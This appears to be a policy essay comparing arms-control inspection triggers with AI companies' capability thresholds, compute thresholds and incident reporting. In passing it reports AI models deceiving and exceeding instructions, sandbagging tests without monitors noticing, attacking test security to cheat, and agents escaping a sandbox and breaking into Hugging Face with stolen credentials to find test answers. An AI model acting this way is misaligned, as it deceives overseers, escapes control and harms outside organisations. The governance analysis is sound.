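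No government can do this yet, because the treaty is not in force. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explain that it will take effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had significant nuclear reactors at the time. India, Israel and Pakistan are among those that have not. An interim organisation has meanwhile built a worldwide monitoring network to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

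### How an inspection would start under the test-ban treaty

Any member could ask to inspect a place in another member's territory or outside every country's jurisdiction, such as on the high seas. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, a request must be based on data from the shared network, "relevant technical information" from a state's own equipment, or both. Treaties call such equipment national technical means, which include satellites, ships, aircraft and seismic stations outside the shared network.

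A defector's story or a newspaper report is not technical information, so neither could support a request by itself. The treaty also excludes data that a government gathered in breach of international law. But these limits apply only to the request. Before the vote, the organisation's Director-General must give the 51-member Executive Council any further information that member states have supplied about the event. A government whose satellite had photographed a suspicious tunnel could therefore base its request on the photographs and then tell the council what an informant had said.

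The deadlines are short. The US government's commentary on this part of the treaty, *Article IV*, goes through them paragraph by paragraph.

| Time since the request | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General has acknowledged the request |
| 6 hours | The government under suspicion has received it |
| 24 hours | All members have received it |
| 96 hours | The council has voted |
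| 6 days | Inspectors have reached the country |

The government under suspicion has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions. If it misses the deadline, the council may vote without its answer. Some negotiators wanted the council to wait for this exchange and a technical evaluation, and to base its vote on them. Others objected that some traces of an underground explosion fade quickly and that a violator could exploit the delay. As a compromise, the council deliberates while the government is being questioned. A government that wants an inspection may first ask the suspected government for an explanation. If it doesn't, it must explain why in its request.

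An inspection needs 30 votes in favour. A simple majority would be 26, and most other important decisions need two-thirds of the council, or 34. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against, so any 22 members could prevent an inspection by doing nothing. The 30-vote requirement settled a long argument between supporters of a "red light" and a "green light". Under a red light, every inspection would have gone ahead unless the council voted to stop it before a deadline. Under a green light, an inspection would have needed a council vote in favour, by two-thirds in some proposals.

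Although an inspection needs the council's approval to start, it continues after the inspectors report unless a majority votes within 72 hours to end it. The report is due within 25 days of the council's approval. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection beyond 60 days each require a separate majority in favour.

If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider penalties. It can charge the requesting state for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. A request that only falls short of 30 votes carries no penalty, which protects a government that honestly mistook an earthquake for an explosion.

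### The dispute over national technical means

Some negotiators wanted to keep national data out of inspection requests. They argued that the few countries with advanced monitoring equipment of their own would use it to discriminate against others. Every member receives the shared network's readings and can check them, but a satellite photograph comes from one government, which chooses what to show and whom to accuse.

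The United States insisted that national technical means were a legitimate way to verify the treaty and a valuable basis for requesting inspections. Some governments' own equipment can detect things that the shared network would miss. If only network data counted, a government with good evidence of a small test might have no right to request an inspection.

The American side won on the main point, since a request can rest on national data alone. A proposal to treat such requests differently from those based on the network also failed. The opponents obtained a phrase about respecting state sovereignty, but the United States thought it added nothing to existing international law. The treaty also forbids members to blind, jam or destroy one another's monitoring equipment when its use is lawful.

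The objection still has some force. Neither kind of data comes from the suspected government, so both are exogenous to that government. But the accuser produces the national data, so a request based only on one country's satellites combines instrument data with an accusation, and the other council members have to decide how far to trust the data. Chalmers and Wingo point out that the accuser may be unwilling to share evidence that reveals what its equipment can do, and that other governments may not understand or believe what they are shown.

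### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a state to demand an inspection without an instrument reading. Making a chemical weapon produces no signal like a seismic wave that stations on other continents can record. Ordinary industry also uses many of the same substances, including chlorine. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that inspectors cannot keep the strict accounts of chemicals that are kept of nuclear material, so they depend more on risk assessment and spot checks.

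Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The requesting member must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, a phrase broad enough to cover witness statements, documents and intercepted messages. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

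The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

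If both councils were evenly divided over a request, the chemical inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not. The test-ban negotiators regarded the chemical treaty as a useful model, according to Chalmers and Wingo, but they allowed fewer kinds of evidence and required more votes. Pairing the narrower evidence with the easier vote might have made more sense, because requiring technical data already excludes many unfounded accusations.

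The chemical treaty is also milder towards an accuser who abuses the procedure. The council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs, but Article IX does not provide for suspending the accuser's right to make further requests. During the visit, the accused government may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

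### Why no government has requested one

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged member states to "establish a precedent" for using the procedure.

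Part of the explanation is that governments often settled their doubts more quietly. Britain reported in 2003 that it had privately raised several concerns about other members' declarations, and that some countries had responded by correcting their declarations or inviting British officials to visit. The OPCW treated many administrative failures as problems that needed assistance, because accusing a member of non-compliance could create political hostility.

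This does not explain the more serious cases. After the nerve agent Novichok poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels and then turned to sanctions and expulsions. A government that makes a formal accusation can expect one in return. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia denied the suspicions and sent its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain. When Germany and six other states asked in 2023 whether Russia had used riot-control agents in combat in Ukraine, Russia answered no and demanded clarification from Germany.

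A challenge inspection also requires a specific location. Laboratory tests can show which poison someone used without showing where they made or stored it, whereas the seismic readings that reveal an explosion also give its approximate location.

In Syria's case, members instead set up a fact-finding mission and later a team to identify those responsible. The council then used its general powers to order Syria to correct its declarations, and the members suspended some of Syria's rights when it failed to do so. These measures reduced the need for a challenge inspection, but none gave inspectors the same right to visit a suspicious place at short notice.

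A government can accuse another of using banned weapons and impose sanctions without requesting an inspection, as the United States did with Sudan. It announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, and later imposed sanctions under American law. The Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan denied the accusation and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW. That October, Human Rights Watch (2025) asked all members of the Convention to support an investigation, including a challenge inspection.

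At a council session in July 2026, the American ambassador called on Sudan to give OPCW staff "unhindered, transparent access". A Sudanese government committee had just reported finding no evidence of chemical weapons. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Sudan's foreign ministry then said the United States had ignored invitations to send its own experts.

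Governments did use the weaker clarification procedure. In June 2025 a *Note Verbale* from the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW (2025) asked the council to consider the allegations and help clarify them, and several countries later asked Sudan for an explanation. An accused state has ten days to answer a request made through the council. If doubts remain after 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of the whole membership. But each further step happens only if a government asks for it. In September 2026 the OPCW told The National (2026) that clarification was still under way and that it was ready to do more "should it be formally requested". The council was still examining the allegations at the end of November, according to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026).

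The United States could impose sanctions based on its own finding, but to request an inspection, it would have to give the OPCW some of the information behind that finding. It would also risk an inspection that found nothing, since much of the evidence of a chlorine attack in 2024 may have disappeared. This may explain why the United States publicly accused Sudan but did not request an inspection, the procedure designed for such accusations.

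### Special inspections and North Korea, 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It can call for a special inspection without an accusation from another state. Its standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons allows this when the agency considers the information it has from a state, including what it learned from routine inspections, to be inadequate.

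The agency must then consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to visit additional locations. If they cannot agree, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it.

In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation two years earlier. The composition of samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, suggested several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites nearby that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Samples of the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

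Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme, and objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. The Board looked at the photographs and on 25 February called on North Korea to give access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. An agreement with the United States the following year postponed the question of access, and the special inspection never took place.

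North Korea's complaint about American intelligence closely resembled the objection to national technical means in the test-ban talks that began the next year. The objection was weaker in North Korea's case because the agency's own samples had revealed the discrepancy, and the photographs mainly showed inspectors where to look.

### Evidence, accusers and the meaning of silence

The three procedures differ in what counts as evidence, who has to ask and what happens if the deciding body does nothing.

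| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Technical data from the shared network or a state's own equipment | Any appropriate information | Any information that leads the agency to think its knowledge inadequate |
| Who must ask | A member state | A member state | The agency |
| If the council or board does nothing | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead | No access unless the state agrees |
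| Record | Treaty not in force | No requests | North Korea refused in 1993 |

Treaty drafters can choose each of these separately. A treaty could accept only instrument data and still let an inspection go ahead unless the council stopped it, which is roughly what the red-light states wanted in the test-ban talks. It could also let the treaty organization's staff make the request, as the IAEA does, so that no government had to accuse another. The eligibility rules discussed in 1960 were another combination. Instruments would have determined which events qualified, and a quota would have replaced a vote on each one.

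The evidence a treaty admits determines which suspicions a government can act on. A strict technical standard prevents forged documents and invented witnesses from triggering an inspection, but it also excludes truthful testimony from an employee of a weapons laboratory. How a treaty treats abstentions matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Abstentions protect the suspected state under the test-ban treaty, which requires votes to approve an inspection, but help the accuser under the chemical treaty, where an inspection proceeds unless enough members vote to stop it.

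### Whether accusation is the bottleneck

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares how treaties organise inspections, using an Uppsala University dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases. Inspectors come from an international institution in 4.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.4 percent in agreements among more countries. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

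They also found that all ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means were in two-country agreements, and concluded that such a clause would be new in a multilateral treaty. The test-ban treaty contradicts that conclusion, since it has many signatories and Article IV contains such a clause, although the treaty is not yet binding.

They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron, so verification "cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse". They call this the "state-accusation bottleneck" and suggest that an AI treaty should use automatic triggers to avoid it. They give no figures to support the claim about patrons. The percentages they report describe how treaties arrange inspections, not how often governments requested them or why governments held back.

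The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports the general claim, since nobody has requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years, but it gives less support to the explanation. A patron cannot veto a challenge inspection and would need 31 votes to stop one. It could still discourage the accuser beforehand or protect the accused from punishment afterwards. But Russia was itself a great power when Britain suspected it in 2018, and the United States has publicly accused Iran and Myanmar of violations without even formally requesting clarification. In these cases and in Sudan's, governments were willing to accuse but not to start a procedure that might require them to reveal evidence, provoke a counter-accusation or produce an inconclusive result.

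Governments can be more willing to use a formal procedure when a public hearing serves their purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, but members can call a formal meeting to discuss an accusation. They have done so twice, in 1997, when Cuba alleged that an American aircraft had spread an insect pest over its crops, and in 2022, when Russia made allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The 1997 meeting reached no definite conclusion, and Cuba let the matter drop. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that Cuba's complaint was at least as much a political gesture as a real request for information.

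Under the test-ban treaty, even a reading that looked exactly like a nuclear explosion would not lead to an inspection unless a member state was willing to request one. The staff who run the monitoring network can process and report its readings, but the treaty does not let them judge whether a country has complied. A request for an inspection would need 30 votes in the council. A powerful friend of the accused state could block the inspection by persuading 22 members to abstain, so the Uppsala argument about such friends applies more strongly to this treaty than to the chemical weapons treaty.

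The data could still make accusations easier. Every member would have the same network readings, so a small country without satellites could request an inspection without exposing a secret source, and other governments could check its reasoning. It is not known whether this would overcome governments' reluctance, because they have argued over seismic events since 1996 with no treaty in force that would let them request an inspection. The US National Academy of Sciences, quoted by Chalmers and Wingo, warned that the council might demand such strong evidence that it would never approve an inspection.

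The IAEA can request a special inspection itself, so no state has to make an accusation, but the agency can be reluctant too. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria let inspectors visit the site once and then refused further access. Some governments and experts urged the agency to request a special inspection, but it did not. An automatic trigger would avoid both that hesitation and the council vote. It would not have been enough at Yongbyon, where North Korea kept inspectors out even though the agency had requested the inspection and the Board had supported it.

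## Compute and capability thresholds as triggers

A developer's capability thresholds do not depend on an accusation, but the developer supplies the evidence, as Soviet crews would have done if the test ban had relied on their seismographs. AI laws also set thresholds for training compute. Training compute is closer to a seismic magnitude because it is a single number that does not show what caused it.

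### How OpenAI's highest cyber threshold fired

OpenAI has published the fullest account of a model crossing a capability threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

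A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

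The finding also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring. It already monitored training and tests in which its strongest models used software tools, and from 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, much as a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead if the council is undecided. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored activity.

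The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown that summer. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into another company's systems, an incident that did not involve Astra. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August for both reasons, so nobody can say how much of the delay the threshold caused.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three pieces of evidence:

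- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had found on its own.
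- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

None of these results meets a threshold that the framework had specified in advance. Unlike the 1960 definition of magnitude 4.75, OpenAI's framework sets out no measuring procedure, and it does not define how many systems are "many" or which tests settle the question. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. OpenAI reached the more burdensome conclusion, which is some evidence that a self-measured trigger can work against the interests of the company that applies it.

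The same company then judged its own safeguards. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5 percent passed comfortably or barely.

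OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. Accounts differ on who does the underlying assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first reported that it could not rule out the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Crossing the company's highest threshold therefore delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it, which the framework allows.

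### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, describes four thresholds and what the company plans to do at each.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security |
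| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply equally strong protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
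| Automated research | Replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and submit risk reports to outside reviewers |

The threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

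Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, two years' progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective, so the condition is much stricter than it sounds. The baseline is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without a significant contribution from AI. Anthropic would still have to decide how much of any acceleration came from automation and how much from additional staff or chips.

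This definition is recent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons since the previous report. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong overall argument about safety, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

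The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones setting the pace. That may be true, but a threshold that leads only to a recommendation for the industry is not an if-then commitment.

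### Google's thresholds and the three cyber standards

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reached the cyberattack threshold if it gave attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments that begin with early-warning tests and end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

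Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. These lower levels prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google now has defined points at which to act earlier, but it still decides when a model has reached them.

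Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' wording and found two incompatible kinds of cyber threshold. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much harm would result compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. They also found no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

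They propose translating the different wordings into expected harm. For each method of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that one succeeds and *h* is the damage from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8 percent, the figure becomes $240 million, so the model adds $140 million. A further factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for access through a public interface, less for restricted access and possibly more if anyone can download the weights.

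This would let an auditor compare companies, but the inputs are very uncertain. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describes its other inputs as illustrative. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2 percent of the central estimate and could not be detected in the total. For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to set any number.

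### How precise the frameworks were in 2025

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scores twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each score.

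Under their ideal if-then rule, a developer would first state how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity. It would then choose an indicator of danger, such as a test score, and an indicator of how well its safeguards work, with a threshold for each. If the danger indicator reached its threshold, the safeguard indicator would have to reach its own, or the developer would pause.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. A company that combined the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which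 covers thresholds and indicators. Companies could therefore improve their governance considerably by copying one another, but they had fewer good practices to copy for measuring risk.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The assessment also focused more on whether commitments were present than on whether they were good, and aviation is a demanding standard for an industry whose most dangerous products do not exist yet. Even so, Stelling and colleagues show that an outsider reading these documents could seldom predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that earned the highest score.

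### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were subject to different thresholds for the same danger. Both companies were testing their models' hacking abilities, but only OpenAI had a threshold that the results could cross.

OpenAI deployed its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February. In August, it wrote that its models before Astra had been assessed at High, not Critical. GPT-5.5 falls within that period, so the framework required safeguards against severe cyber harm before its release. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though every new model could reach High.

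Anthropic had no corresponding rule. Until February, its policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and version 3.4 did not restore it. Because the policy had no cyber threshold, Claude Mythos Preview could have outperformed GPT-5.5 on every hacking test without triggering anything under the policy.

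The difference between the companies is therefore not evidence of which model was more dangerous. If readers treat the absence of a triggered threshold as a sign of safety, the company with fewer thresholds will look safer. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, since a company can add safeguards that no policy requires, but it had made no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

Anthropic took such a voluntary precaution at the end of November, when it decided to delay its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release, whereas *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (SecurityWeek, 2026) describes a delay to training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could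 last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date for reconsidering the delay but no condition that anyone outside the company could check.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's internal tests had a larger effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

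OpenAI gave up a lot by cancelling the model. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model would carry out without human help. Deception and exceeding instructions also matter most on these tasks, since nobody is watching each step.

The reasons OpenAI gave concern GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, not its capabilities. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the highest cyber threshold, Critical, and gone on sale within days. The decisions on the two models may still be connected. OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model with Astra's hacking abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", meaning that it must reliably act as its developers intend. If so, the Critical threshold made good behaviour one of the required safeguards, which GPT-6.1 Astra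 lacked. But OpenAI had not published a maximum rate of deception, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the test results.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The requirement would move the decision earlier and apply to every such run, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold.

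### Training compute as a seismic magnitude

A compute threshold is much more exact. The European Union sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs for frontier models ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

The compute count covers more than the main training run. The European law's recitals include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and the Californian definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Neither includes the computation a model uses when people run it after release.

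For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the main run with the formula

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the European threshold. With 5 trillion tokens it would use 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and cross it. To reach the American threshold, the same model would need about 42 trillion.

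The developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. A hundred thousand such chips would perform about 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time.

Compute has an advantage over any capability test because the developer can calculate it before training starts. The European law makes use of this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

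Compute is a poor measure of danger, however, because the capability that a given amount of compute produces depends on algorithms and data, which keep changing. In the illustration Anthropic uses to define its research threshold, better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would need only 10<sup>25</sup> after about two years and one month. A fixed compute threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was written to cover.

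Compute also leaves out most of the factors that determine harm in the expected-harm formula. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in their training data, their safeguards and the tools users give them. The European law partly accounts for this by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

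Compute thresholds mainly determine which developers must manage risk, leaving much of the method up to them. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the European law by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their framework. These laws thus use an exact number to identify companies, which must then write their own commitments, usually in much vaguer terms. The fines may even encourage vagueness, because precise commitments are easier to break.

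Companies also separate their legal and voluntary commitments. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An observer may therefore have to check two sets of thresholds at the same company to find out whether a model has triggered a commitment.

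### What outside testing would change

All the triggers in current use that this comparison covers are self-measured.

| Trigger | Who supplies the signal | Who decides whether it has fired | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber thresholds | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | Self-measured |
| Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds | Anthropic's tests and estimates | Anthropic | Self-measured |
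| Google DeepMind's capability levels | Google DeepMind's tests | Google DeepMind | Self-measured |
| OpenAI's bar for GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests | OpenAI | Self-measured, with no published threshold |
| European and American compute thresholds | The developer's count | The developer at first, subject to regulators | Self-measured |

Compute is the easiest of these to make exogenous, because a data centre operator could meter it without understanding the model. An exogenous capability trigger would require someone other than the developer to run the tests. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test models for some developers. An institute can choose questions the developer has not seen, make its own attempt to draw out the model's best performance, and give competing models the same test. In April, an institute could have scored GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos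 Preview on the same scale, even though only one of their developers had a cyber threshold.

A shared test could also provide the numerical threshold that the wording of companies' commitments lacks. Anterola and colleagues base part of their cyber analysis on a practice range where a model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A commitment could require stronger safeguards once a model completed all 32 steps in, say, three of ten attempts. That would resemble the 1960 rule that half the stations had to record magnitude 4.75. Success on a practice range is not the same as success against a defended company, but the parties would argue about the threshold before seeing the result.

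Testing by an institute is not enough to create an exogenous trigger. A seismograph in Japan recorded American explosions without permission, but an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The developer may decide which version to hand over, when, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Outside testers and the company may also both fail to notice a model deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to do badly in tests, could do so without its monitors noticing.

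For an institute's score to work as an exogenous trigger, a law or contract would have to guarantee access to the model, name the test and the score, and require the safeguards without leaving the decision to the developer. OpenAI promised in August that government agencies would test Astra, but the company itself decided that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's policy goes further, recommending that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

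## Incident reports and whistleblowing as triggers

Developers use capability tests and compute counts to look for danger before it causes harm. Incident reports describe what has already happened, including things nobody thought to test for. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) repeatedly left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

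An incident report leads to change only after several steps. Someone must notice the event, and the developer must realise that its model was responsible. If the event meets a legal definition, a reporting deadline starts. An authority then receives the report but may not be required to act on it. Reporting laws deal mostly with the later steps, but in several of the 2026 incidents, problems arose at the first two.

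### How the break-in at Hugging Face became known

The best-documented incident is the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The models were confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials.

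Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed it some days later.

So the victim knew about the break-in before the developer knew it was responsible. A reporting duty that starts when the developer discovers an incident could not have produced an earlier report. But OpenAI had some warning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

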